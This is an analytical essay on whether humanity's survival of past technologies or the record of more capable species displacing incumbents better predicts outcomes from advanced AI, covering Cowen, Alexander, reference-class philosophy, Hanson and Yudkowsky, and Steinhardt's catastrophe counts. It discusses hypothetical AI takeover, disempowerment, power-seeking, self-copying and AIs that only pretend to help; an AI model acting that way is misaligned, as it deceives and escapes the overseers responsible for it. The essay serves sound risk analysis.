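# Past tools or newly arrived intelligent species: which survival record bears on AI

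## Two records of survival that give opposite forecasts

Some researchers and writers expect that artificial intelligence (AI), once it exceeds human abilities in most fields, could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Others think this is unlikely, and many of them argue that people have invented dangerous things for thousands of years and humanity has survived. A common answer is that when a more capable species arrived among less capable ones in the past, the less capable ones disappeared. Both sides are making a *survival induction*. They infer how a new danger will probably turn out from how often people, or other species, survived similar dangers before. But they use different records and reach opposite forecasts.

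### Cowen and Alexander

Two American bloggers brought the records together in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, compared AI to fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. He wrote that nobody living at the start of any of these had much idea of the changes it would bring. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suspected that it contributed to the wars of religion. He still thought that anyone replaying world history would accept it without hesitation. He concluded that the long run calls for "radical agnosticism". He considered every specific scenario unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone, and thought a long argument for that scenario should not impress people much, because destruction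 is easier to describe than how a society holds together. He wanted AI development to go ahead, along with work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), some of which he had funded.

Cowen's essay doesn't count the technologies that people have survived, and his comparison is more about foresight and net benefit than survival. But he classes AI as a technology without arguing for it, and he treats alignment research as the sort of improvement people make to every technology.

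The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog within three days, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared.) The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. Alexander gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because they didn't know what would happen next.

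He then considered three better arguments that Cowen might have had in mind. The first is that death is improbable because it is only one of many possible outcomes. This fails because anyone can lengthen the list at will, for example by adding that the aliens may be missionaries, scientists, or short of uranium. The second is that an unproven danger counts as zero, but doctors who reasoned that way early in 2020 told people that the new coronavirus did not spread between humans. The third is that things very rarely kill humanity, so one should stay with that very low frequency unless there is a strong argument against it.

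To this last version Alexander replied with two counts. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed humanity, which gives a frequency of about 0%. There have also been, he said, about a dozen occasions on which a sapient species produced a more intelligent successor, as australopithecus did with *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* with *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. That gives about 100%. (He offers no evidence that the successors killed anyone, and a species can also end by evolving into a later one.)

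Alexander's own forecast, in the same post, was 33%. He produced the 100% to show how easily one count can be answered with another, which people on the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis", and to argue that a count is useful only with a reason for choosing it. He had first given the 33% two weeks earlier in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which uses neither count. The question there is which arrives first: an AI that can invent and use superweapons alone, while people try to stop it, or somewhat less dangerous AIs that can work out, with human help, how to prevent this. Alexander expected the helpful ones first, but his estimate was still as high as a third because some of them might only pretend to help. The estimates he collected from other people ran from 2% to above 90%, so people can evidently take the danger seriously and still choose almost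 any figure between his two base rates.

Cowen responded, and Alexander replied. According to *Open Thread 270*, a notice on Alexander's blog, they disagreed partly over whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen. That is a fair question, since Alexander reconstructed the induction from past inventions and Cowen never stated it. The wider dispute continues. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) mentions that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could act on.

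### Reference classes and base rates

An insurer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a twenty-year-old woman from a quiet village asks for a car insurance quote. The insurer's files show that 12% of drivers her age make a claim in a given year, and 3% of drivers from her village do. Each group is a *reference class*, a set of past cases with which we group a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. The frequency of the outcome in that set is the *base rate*.

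Both figures are correct and she belongs to both groups, yet one figure is four times the other. The insurer needs some idea of what causes accidents, and whether youth matters more than empty roads, to decide which figure to use. It can't decide by checking the files again.

A large insurer can resolve the conflict by using the record of twenty-year-old drivers who live in villages. Nobody can do this for an AI that surpasses people in general, because no past case was both a human invention and more capable than its inventors.

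Someone forecasting AI can choose between two classes of past cases. The *tool class* consists of past technologies, which act only as people use them. The *newcomer class* consists of cases in which a more capable species or lineage arrived among existing ones. The *newcomer* is the one that arrives, and the *incumbent* is the one already there, whose survival is in question. When *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe, it was the newcomer and the Neanderthals were the incumbents. In a forecast about AI, humans are the incumbents, although people usually read the story of their own species from the newcomer's position.

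### The arguments written out

The induction from the tool class goes like this:

1. Since the beginning of agriculture people have made about a hundred major inventions, and humanity has survived all of them.
2. If nearly all past members of a class turned out one way, the next member will probably turn out that way too.
3. *AI is a tool, as those inventions were.*
4. So humanity will probably survive AI.

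And the induction from the newcomer class:

1. About a dozen times a more capable species has succeeded an existing one, and each time the incumbent has died out.
2. If nearly all past members of a class turned out one way, the next member will probably turn out that way too.
3. *AI is a newcomer, more capable than the human incumbents.*
4. So humanity will probably not survive AI.

Premise 2 is the same in both arguments. The two versions of premise 1 cover different parts of the past, and both can be true. If one were false, its own argument would suffer, but the other would be no stronger. The disagreement is in premise 3 (in italics) and is about what kind of thing AI is.

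People build AI, so even someone who fears it as a newcomer can agree that it is an invention. If premise 3 of the first argument were only that AI is an invention, a person could accept it along with premise 3 of the second argument and reach two incompatible forecasts. The first argument excludes the second only if its premise 3 is the stronger claim that AI, like a plough or a printing press, does nothing except as people use it.

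*AI risks* (2023), a blog post from the time of the exchange, states this stronger claim in everyday terms. The author draws up two lists. The first contains things that are dangerous to people when left to themselves, such as fire, the smallpox virus, hippos and asteroids. The second contains things that are dangerous only when somebody uses them badly, such as knives, opiates and information. Humans clearly belong on the first list, and the worry about AI is that it does too. The author puts AI on the second, and compares the idea that a cleverer computer might start to act on its own to the idea that a sufficiently sharp knife might decide to cut someone. Computers have become vastly better at chess, drawing and essays, yet none has asked its owner not to switch it off. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to talk as if it had thoughts and desires of its own, Microsoft easily stopped it.

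The author says that even a slight sign of pushback as the systems improve would count against this argument. The argument is therefore only as good as the observations behind it, which stop in March 2023.

The lists also include things that are neither tools nor more capable species, which the two inductions leave out. Fire, one of Cowen's own examples, is on the list with the hippos because it spreads without anybody's help, yet people have lived with it for a very long time. Smallpox and asteroids are on that list too. So a person who denies that AI is a tool has not yet shown that it is a newcomer. The newcomer induction needs its own support for premise 3, that AI will act for itself *and* be more capable than people in the ways that decided the earlier cases. One can also reject both versions of the premise, which is close to Alexander's own position. He said of AI above the human level,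 as he did of the starship, that humanity has never been in this situation and has no base rate for it.

### What counts as surviving

Both conclusions depend on what "survive" means, and people use the word loosely. In the strictest sense, a species fails to survive only through *extinction*, when no members are left. Looser uses also count as failure a *collapse in numbers*, in which most but not all members die, and *disempowerment*, in which the members live on, perhaps in great numbers, but have lost control over their own future.

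Writers on AI often conflate these. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander describes his 33% as the chance of "existential risk" in one place and "human extinction" in another. Existential risk is usually the broader term, covering futures that are permanently and drastically worse as well as extinction. In *My views on "doom"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) lists the difference between dying and having a bad future as one of two distinctions that often confuse people about his views. He thinks there is a good chance of bad futures in which AI systems take over but humanity does not go extinct.

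The difference in numbers can be large. In *My AI Opinions*, which Alexander published in June 2026, he separates the outcomes himself. He imagines a point after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to be rid of them, and puts at 20% the chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails what humanity can become. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80%, so the chance of one or the other is

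0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

A reader who asks him whether humanity will survive AI could thus come away with 80% or with 56%, depending on what the reader meant. (The 30% is broader than disempowerment by AI. It also covers a nuclear war or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence, and AIs that faithfully serve a regime with abhorrent values.)

The two records are much more informative about some of these outcomes than others. The record of a hundred inventions gives a meaningful figure only for extinction. It counts an invention as a success if anyone was still alive afterward, however many people the invention helped to kill, so the count of failures stays at zero despite the wars that Cowen associates with the printing press. The record also contains no case of a technology itself disempowering people, but that is true by definition, because a tool acts only as people use it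 and so could never have taken control from them.

Alexander's dozen successions are likewise a count of extinctions. Outcomes across the whole newcomer class are more varied. Gorillas and chimpanzees have survived the arrival of a more capable species, but in smaller numbers, and people now decide what becomes of their forests. They would be survivors in a count of extinctions but losses in a count of disempowerment. The class therefore includes examples of all three outcomes, and its base rate depends on which of them one counts. For long-dead species the choice is narrower, because bones can show that a population shrank or vanished but can hardly show that it had first lost control of its future.

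AI might remain a tool in the full sense, doing only what its users want, while a small group uses it to rule everybody else. Alexander includes this kind of disempowerment among the routes to a curtailed future. Neither the hundred inventions that humanity survived nor the dozen extinct hominins provide a basis for estimating how likely it is.

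## What makes a reference class the right one

Philosophers call the insurer's difficulty with the young driver the *reference class problem*. The same case belongs to many classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each.

The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). A man of forty has tuberculosis, and we want to know the probability that he will die. We could use the death rate among men of forty, among people with tuberculosis, or among any of the many other classes he belongs to. Reichenbach thought it obvious that we should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics".

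A narrower class resembles the man more closely, so its death rate is more relevant to him. It also has fewer people in it, and at some point the rate becomes too unreliable to use. Reichenbach's rule is to stop just before that point. For the man this works well, because doctors have treated many forty-year-old men with tuberculosis. (The blog post adds that reliable statistics already imply detailed knowledge of causes, which will matter below.)

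Reichenbach's rule gives no answer for AI. The class we would want, inventions more capable than their inventors, is empty. Reichenbach would have us widen it until we have statistics, but we can widen it in two ways. Dropping "more capable" gives inventions in general, and dropping "inventions" gives more capable newcomers in general. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower.

In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, the philosopher Paul Thorn discusses cases of this kind, in which we have good frequency data for two classes but none for their overlap. Most followers of Reichenbach hold that we can't infer anything in such cases. Thorn thinks this is too strict and that we can often still draw a reasonable conclusion. But the two records that might bear on AI are a hard case for any such method, because on Alexander's figures the frequency of extinction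 is about 0% in one class and about 100% in the other. We could average them to get 50%, but that number wouldn't be based on anything we know about AI.

### Changing the meaning of probability, or the method

Perhaps the trouble comes from treating a probability as a frequency, and would go away if we meant something else by the word. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that it would not. He went through the main alternatives and found a version of the problem in each:

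- On the *classical* interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which something happens. It then depends on how we divide up the possibilities.
- On the *propensity* interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and we have to decide which features of the situation belong to the set-up.
- On the *logical* interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, and this can change with the evidence we include and how we describe it.
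- On the *subjectivist* interpretation, it is a person's degree of belief. If we require only that someone's beliefs fit together, almost any forecast about AI is allowed. If we also require them to match known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies.

Some versions of these interpretations avoid the reference class problem, but Hájek argued that they put so few limits on probabilities that it is unclear why they should guide anyone's decisions. He proposed treating every probability as relative to a description. The chance of extinction could then, without contradiction, be low given that AI is an invention and high given that it is a newcomer. A government deciding whether to allow AI would still need to know which figure to act on, and Hájek accepted that this part of the problem remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point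 against a proposal to treat probabilities about individuals simply as degrees of belief, since we would still have to work out which objective considerations ought to constrain those beliefs.

Lawyers face this problem in court, where the two sides benefit from different reference classes. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng mentions disputes over toxic substances, property values and drug smuggling, and warns that people can manipulate the statistics if there is no principle for choosing classes. He proposes borrowing from *model selection*, the branch of statistics for choosing among rival models of the same data. Roughly, a model scores higher the better it fits the data and lower the more complicated it is.

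We can try this on the two records by pooling them. Sorting the cases into inventions and newcomers fits perfectly, since humanity survived all of the inventions and, on Alexander's count, no incumbent survived a newcomer. But other ways of sorting fit just as well. *Homo sapiens* was the species at risk in all of the hundred inventions and none of the dozen successions, so we could sort the cases by whether *Homo sapiens* was at risk. That rule is no more complicated, and it puts AI with the survivals. Both ways of sorting fit every case we have and disagree only about AI.

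More data would normally help decide between equally plausible reference classes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, by Roth and Tolbert, argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. The tools could therefore help an insurer with a million drivers, but someone forecasting whether humanity will survive AI has only one case to predict.

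### Which properties carry over to new cases

Sorting by species looks like a trick, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what is wrong with such tricks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, his most famous contribution was to point out that induction requires distinguishing properties we can project onto new cases from properties we can't.

Nelson Goodman invented a color called *grue*. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald people have examined so far is both green and grue, so the same stones support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These claims make different predictions about the first emerald someone examines after the date. Everybody expects it to be green, but the number of emeralds examined can't be the reason, because it is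 the same for both claims.

A pessimist about AI could argue the same way. Call an invention *provisionally survivable* if it comes before machines that outdo people and people survive it, or if it comes after them and people don't. All hundred inventions fit this description, just as they fit "survivable". An optimist could reply that animal newcomers are fatal to incumbents and machine newcomers are harmless, which also fits every past case. These properties are contrived, but we can't dismiss them for that alone, because the difference between an animal and a machine, unlike a date on the calendar, might affect the outcome.

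The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that we can project "green" to new cases, but not "grue", because only "green" is a *natural kind* term, one that picks out a real grouping in nature. John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, replied that we have no general account of natural kinds. In practice, scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories, so the appeal to natural kinds depends on what people know about the subject.

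Norton's own view starts from two inductions that have the same form:

1. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
2. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemistry books rely on the first kind after measuring only a few samples. The second is fragile, and the difference has nothing to do with how many samples anyone has melted. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. A fact about elements thus licenses the first induction, and there is no such fact about wax. (Even the fact about elements holds only in general, since sulfur has several forms with different melting points.)

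Norton concludes that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones. His slogan is "All induction is local". Each induction depends on a fact about its own subject, whether or not the person making it is aware of that fact. We make an induction safer by learning more about the subject and checking the fact.

At first sight, surviving some technologies is weak evidence that we will survive another. The word "technology" covers ploughs, alphabets, vaccines and hydrogen bombs, and people may have survived these for quite different reasons. The class "more capable newcomer" isn't obviously better, since one newcomer might be more capable because it plans further ahead, and another because it hunts from a distance or raises more children.

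One objection is that this standard is too strict. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton against one of his critics, cites the philosopher Thomas Kelly for the view that the natural place to attack the theory is where people seem to reason well by induction without knowing a fact that licenses the inference. If a hundred different waxes had all melted at 91°C, for example, we would suspect a common reason long before we found it. Similarly, the variety of the hundred inventions people have survived may be evidence that something general has protected us. This seems right, but we can't tell from the count whether the unknown reason extends to AI.

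A reference class is evidence about AI only to the extent that the cause of its outcomes also applies to AI. If people have survived their inventions because they stop using what is killing them, and an invention does nothing once people stop using it, then the record supports optimism about AI only if people could stop using AI too. If they survived because almost none of the inventions was powerful enough to kill everyone, then most of the hundred cases are irrelevant to any invention that is.

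The relevance of the newcomer record also depends on why the incumbents died out. If they died out because newcomers ate the same food in the same places, the record is a weak reason to fear AI, which doesn't eat, though it would still need land and energy. If they died out because newcomers usually got their way when their interests conflicted, the record may well apply to AI, provided that AI has something like interests.

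We can't decide between such explanations by adding more cases of the same kind. Norton mentions the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test*, which a hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass if it were false. The plough is not a severe test of the claim that humanity can survive any invention, because people would have survived the plough even if the claim were false. Similarly, the disappearance of a species shortly after a newcomer arrived is weak evidence that the newcomer caused it if the climate would soon have wiped the species out anyway. A few cases in which one possible cause was present and the others were absent could be better evidence than the rest of the record.

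### Where the outside view has worked

People who forecast from reference classes often do so because psychologists have found that it works. As the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains, someone who takes the *inside view* predicts from the details of the problem, and someone who takes the *outside view* looks at similar past situations and predicts from how those turned out. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.)

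Its example of a team designing an academic curriculum comes from an episode that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described in 1993. Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgment and decision-making. The members' estimates of the time needed ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, and the team ended up taking eight years.

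Experiments with ordinary tasks support the same conclusion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky summarizes two in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one study, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only estimated when they would finish said four days before, on average. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked when they had usually finished similar work, they said one day before.

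In the shopping study, thinking through the details made people's forecasts worse. The essay study is closer to reference class forecasting proper, because the students' own past experience would have given them the right answer. They ignored it, and their forecasts were wrong by nine days.

Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing another ball from a barrel after many draws. The student is the same, the essays are much alike, and whatever delayed the earlier essays will probably delay the next one. This similarity is Norton's licensing fact. It also explains why the students' reasons for expecting this time to be different deserved little weight, since they had presumably had such reasons before.

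The error in the experiments also has a known direction. People who plan their own work expect to finish too early, and consulting the past corrects this by moving their estimates later. Forecasts about AI have no such known bias. Someone who reasons in detail about AI might be too frightened by a vivid story or too reassured by a plan for preventing disaster, and the shopping and essay studies don't show which mistake is more common.

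### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In October 2005, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing on the extropy-chat mailing list about how far the method extends beyond essays and shopping. They had been discussing Kahneman and Lovallo's work, and the case they were arguing over was when AI would arrive.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, held that no past situation was similar enough to serve as a reference class. He said an outside view needs data that are close to *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that the same process produces every outcome and no outcome affects another, as with repeated throws of one die. Anything looser is an analogy, and people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be.

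Hanson suggested a class that could cover even an unprecedented event: all predictions of events that the predictors said were unlike anything before. We could then count how often those events happened. Yudkowsky thought this proved his point, because Hanson already had a good idea of what the collection would show. He asked why Hanson didn't use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the members of Hanson's class either, so somebody would have to decide which predictions belong in it, and would most easily remember the ones that suit their thesis. In the curriculum case, nobody had to invent a class, because an expert could say what had happened when other teams tried much the same thing.

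Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition. He quoted their warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information that could support an outside view, and that ignoring what is special about a case can seem irresponsible. He said one can do statistics on any set of cases, although some models will work better than others and deliberately leaving things out can bias the result. He argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a large improvement. He compared this to simple linear models, which often predict better than human experts even though the world isn't linear.

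In Yudkowsky's defense, I think the parallel is weaker than it looks, because researchers can test a linear model on many cases with known outcomes. Hanson's general claim may be true of forecasting as a whole but not of forecasts that nobody can test this way.

The argument came up again on LessWrong in 2010, after a user called taw had proposed dismissing belief in the Singularity (here, AI rapidly improving itself until it far exceeds people). Taw classed it with "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which he or she said have a success rate of 0%.

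Replying in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky considered this class alongside one of Hanson's. Hanson had grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. On his figures, the number of hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that the next such period would have a doubling time of one or two weeks. For the sake of argument, Yudkowsky then offered a third class whose only past members were the origin of life and the appearance of human design alongside evolution. Anyone who had expected things to continue as usual at either point would have been badly wrong.

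AI can be grouped with failed prophecies, the industrial revolution or the origin of life, and each comparison gives a different forecast. Yudkowsky called this exchange of classes *reference class tennis*. He complained that nobody can lose at it, because whatever happens, someone can say afterward that it was similar to the cases that turned out that way. Alexander's paired base rates, thirteen years later, are another example.

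Yudkowsky proposed a condition for relying on the outside view alone. There must be many past cases, the new case must be as similar to them as they are to each other, and similar forces must be at work in all of them. Student essays meet this condition. If AI has goals of its own and every past invention lacked them, then AI does not meet it when compared with past inventions, because it differs from all of them in a respect that they share. This holds even though inventions such as the printing press and vaccines have little else in common.

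Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had treated him unfairly, since Hanson had given many other arguments about AI and had never tried to end the discussion. He also thought that inside and outside views were two ends of a scale. Outside views use abstractions close to the surface, whose value is widely known, while inside views use more internal ones, with longer chains of inference. He cared about how well grounded the abstractions are. He wanted people who rely on terms such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" to say what detail these terms leave out, and to look at how well others have done using them.

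Yudkowsky replied by asking how the discussion could continue if being closer to the surface was enough to win it. He suggested removing the labels, listing the bare events, and judging how much they seem to help in predicting the future one. He thought that agriculture, for example, would then help little in predicting self-improving AI.

"Technology" is a surface abstraction with a long history of use, as Hanson would want, but its familiarity doesn't show that the things it groups together are dangerous for the same reasons. "More capable" is vaguer and has hardly any track record in forecasting. Listing the bare events, as Yudkowsky recommends, is a good way to check both classes, but someone still has to decide which features of those events matter.

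Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about contact with aliens, a case close to the newcomer record. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to look at previous examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't just as obvious to extrapolate from contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and so expect extremely peaceful aliens. So people who agree on the cases can still disagree about whether to predict from how often an outcome occurred or from how outcomes changed over time.

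Since then, people have come to use the phrase "outside view" even more loosely. According to the EA Forum entry, they also use it for taking other people's opinions into account and for looking at oneself from a third-person perspective. Some have proposed dropping the phrase, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI. He complains that it now covers extending trends, deferring to experts, distrusting claims that sound weird, and even plain intuition, and that all of these gain credibility from experiments that tested something else. He would rather people named the method they are using. He calls it *analogy* when someone is torn between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species. Analogy is like using a reference class, but with fewer cases and looser similarities.

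### Four questions for both records

The two records are analogies and may still have value, but their reliability as guides to AI has to be shown, as the essay studies showed it for students' past deadlines. Four questions help assess each record. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the record gives little guidance about AI, however long it is. The other two affect how much weight a relevant record deserves.

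1. *Is there a common cause?* Something should explain why the past cases ended as they did, and it should be the same thing in most of them. It helps if there are also cases where the cause was absent and the outcome was different.

2. *Does AI share it?* This is a question about what AI systems are like and what they can do, so the answer may change as the systems change. It may also be yes for some AI systems and no for others.

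3. *Are the cases independent?* If one species spread across a continent and five others vanished, we have something closer to one case than to five. The same goes for inventions that people survived thanks to the same institution or the same piece of luck.

4. *Did someone pick the class before knowing its result?* Everyone who uses these records already knows roughly how they come out, so neither can pass this in full. The next best thing is a list that historians or paleontologists compiled for another purpose, with a rule for membership that keeps the awkward cases in.

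## The record of past technologies

Alexander gave the tool induction only one sentence before rejecting it, but it deserves a fuller statement. The hundred or so inventions range from crops and alphabets to engines and bombs, and people made them for very different purposes. Some frightened the people who first saw them, and armies used some to kill millions. But humanity survived them all, and its population has grown about a thousandfold in the last ten thousand years, according to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Someone who predicted that humanity would survive each new invention would have been right every time, without knowing how any of them worked.

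People who argue this way often add that every generation has feared that some new technology would end the world. If earlier generations had argued for their fears as well as people do today, their mistakes would be a good reason to discount today's warnings. *On AI Doom* reviews the usual examples and finds that few of them fit. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might set off fusion in the atmosphere, but they mostly stopped worrying after calculating that it would not. In 1974 biologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but they weren't afraid of extinction, and they resumed work a year later after agreeing on safety rules. Members of the public feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole, but physicists did not take the idea seriously. The essay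 finds that nuclear weapons are the only past technology that caused a long-lasting fear for humanity's survival among experts as well as the public.

The record of false alarms contains only one case, nuclear weapons, and it isn't clear that the alarm about them was false. The same essay credits a great deal of diplomacy for the absence of a nuclear war and says that one nearly happened a couple of times. Bostrom thinks people were also lucky. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which white balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have such weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard couldn't have known this when he thought of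 the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom argues that if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

Luck can't be the whole explanation, because if black balls were common, people would probably have drawn one by now. The record is therefore evidence that they are rare among the kinds of inventions people have made so far. (Formulas such as Laplace's rule of succession turn a run like this into a probability for the next draw.) But any count of human extinctions will be zero, because nobody would be left to count one. Counts of smaller disasters don't have this problem, since people survive to record them.

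### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counted past disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023). He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divided each event's death toll by the world population when the event began. He called an event a *catastrophe* if it killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and a *strict catastrophe* if it killed at least 1% in less than ten years. He found 85 catastrophes, of which 17 were strict.

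Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the study, lists the 17 events with their death tolls. Its table shows eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, though the text swaps the last two numbers. The worst was the Black Death, which killed about 27% of humanity between 1346 and 1353, followed by the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, which killed about 15%. None of the others reached 5%.

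Since earlier records are less complete, Steinhardt took his rates from the period after 1500. It contains 11 strict catastrophes, or about 2% per year. For larger disasters he relied on a pattern he saw in the data, in which a disaster that kills ten times as many people is about ten times as rare. This gives 0.2% per year for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Over the next 25 years, the chance of one is roughly

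0.002 × 25 = 0.05,

or 5%. This figure depends heavily on the pattern, because both catastrophes of that size happened before 1500. (At 0.2% per year we would expect about one since then, so finding none is no surprise.)

Steinhardt also considered technological disasters as a category, but their death tolls were much smaller. He concluded that "the mere presence of technology" can't raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. This record is better evidence than the count of extinctions, because a technology that killed one person in a hundred would have counted as a catastrophe, and historians would have survived to record it.

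The result depends on how Steinhardt sorted the events. He lists World War II, which killed about 3% of humanity, as a war, even though bombers, tanks and artillery did much of the killing. Readers on the forum MetaFilter made a similar complaint in *The rate of catastrophes appears roughly constant over time* (2023), a discussion of his study, where one doubted that the catastrophes since the mid-nineteenth century were independent of the industrial revolution. In Steinhardt's defense, his table shows that the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China killed a larger share of humanity than World War II did, so people evidently don't need modern weapons to kill on this scale, though he warns that many historical figures are guesswork. Technology also prevents deaths. Steinhardt counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, and thinks better food production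 and storage may explain the difference.

A past rate is a good guide only if it is steady. Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the years from 1500 to 1900, and neither found evidence that the rate had varied between decades. But he wasn't sure that years are the right unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before, so if catastrophes come with economic growth, there should now be many more of them per decade. He saw no sign of this, but he hadn't analyzed it in detail. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that technology becomes more destructive as it becomes more powerful, which is a reason to keep worrying about a rising rate. Steinhardt himself made an exception for a large nuclear war, in which technology could directly cause a catastrophe that the record before 1945 gives no warning of.

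Steinhardt reasoned that if being a technology doesn't make something catastrophic, we should find out what does, and then look for new technologies with that property, so he didn't conclude that AI is safe. For this search he added a second record, of species that went extinct. His list of past causes of catastrophe includes invasive species and humans as a result, along with epidemics, famines, wars, political turmoil, climate change and natural disasters.

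Steinhardt thought these all have a way to do harm on a very large scale. A volcanic eruption or a change in climate is large to begin with. A germ or an invasive species starts small but copies itself, and human groups coordinate. Most inventions do none of this, but an engineered pathogen would copy itself, and he thought AI could both copy itself and coordinate. AI can also adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train AI systems to work together in groups far larger than the 150 or so people he says humans evolved to coordinate with.

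Steinhardt counted some things in AI's favor, including the harmless record of other technologies and the help AI might give against famine and climate change. But he noted that many technologies have such advantages, while almost none copy themselves, adapt *and* coordinate. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 10 points are his judgment and don't come from the count. So even Steinhardt, who gives the tool record its best statistical support, uses it only as a starting point. He decides how far to move from it partly by asking how much AI resembles an invading species.

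### Why people have survived their tools

The tool induction also requires an explanation of what has protected people from their inventions. Several factors may have done so, and perhaps only some of them apply to AI.

The simplest explanation for humanity's survival of past technologies is that *tools have no aims of their own*. They do harm through accidents and side effects, or because someone uses them to do harm, and very few people want to kill everyone. (Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and they are the main reason he worries about nuclear weapons that are easy to make.) The same protection would apply to AI if it pursued only the goals its users gave it, including during long tasks without supervision. A very capable system could in principle meet this condition.

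*Tools also stop when their users stop.* An engine stops when nobody refuels it, and a printing press stops when nobody runs it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people in the same way. People supply its electricity, chips and network cables, and it can't maintain itself without them. To do without people, it would need fully automated mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people would have a chance to intervene at each step toward such an economy. A superintelligent AI might persuade people to build what it needs, but the paper recommends treating this like online fraud, by training people and developing software to detect it.

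Their argument shows that people could stop today's AI, but not that they would. Bostrom points out that our civilization can't un-invent things, and the history of nuclear weapons supports him. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared Germany would, and kept working on it after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union had one too four years after the war ended. People would have this protection against AI only if they kept control of what it runs on and were willing to switch it off when their competitors might not.

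*The harm that tools do usually stays in one place.* When a bridge collapses or a rocket explodes, the damage doesn't spread, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out. The paper compares an AI seeking power against its designers' wishes to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, which becomes harder to contain the further it spreads. Harm from a faulty AI system would stay contained if the system couldn't copy itself to other computers or acquire money and equipment, and if people didn't run it everywhere at once. Some older technologies already do widespread harm, such as burning fossil fuels, which affects the climate of the whole planet, though slowly enough to give people time to respond.

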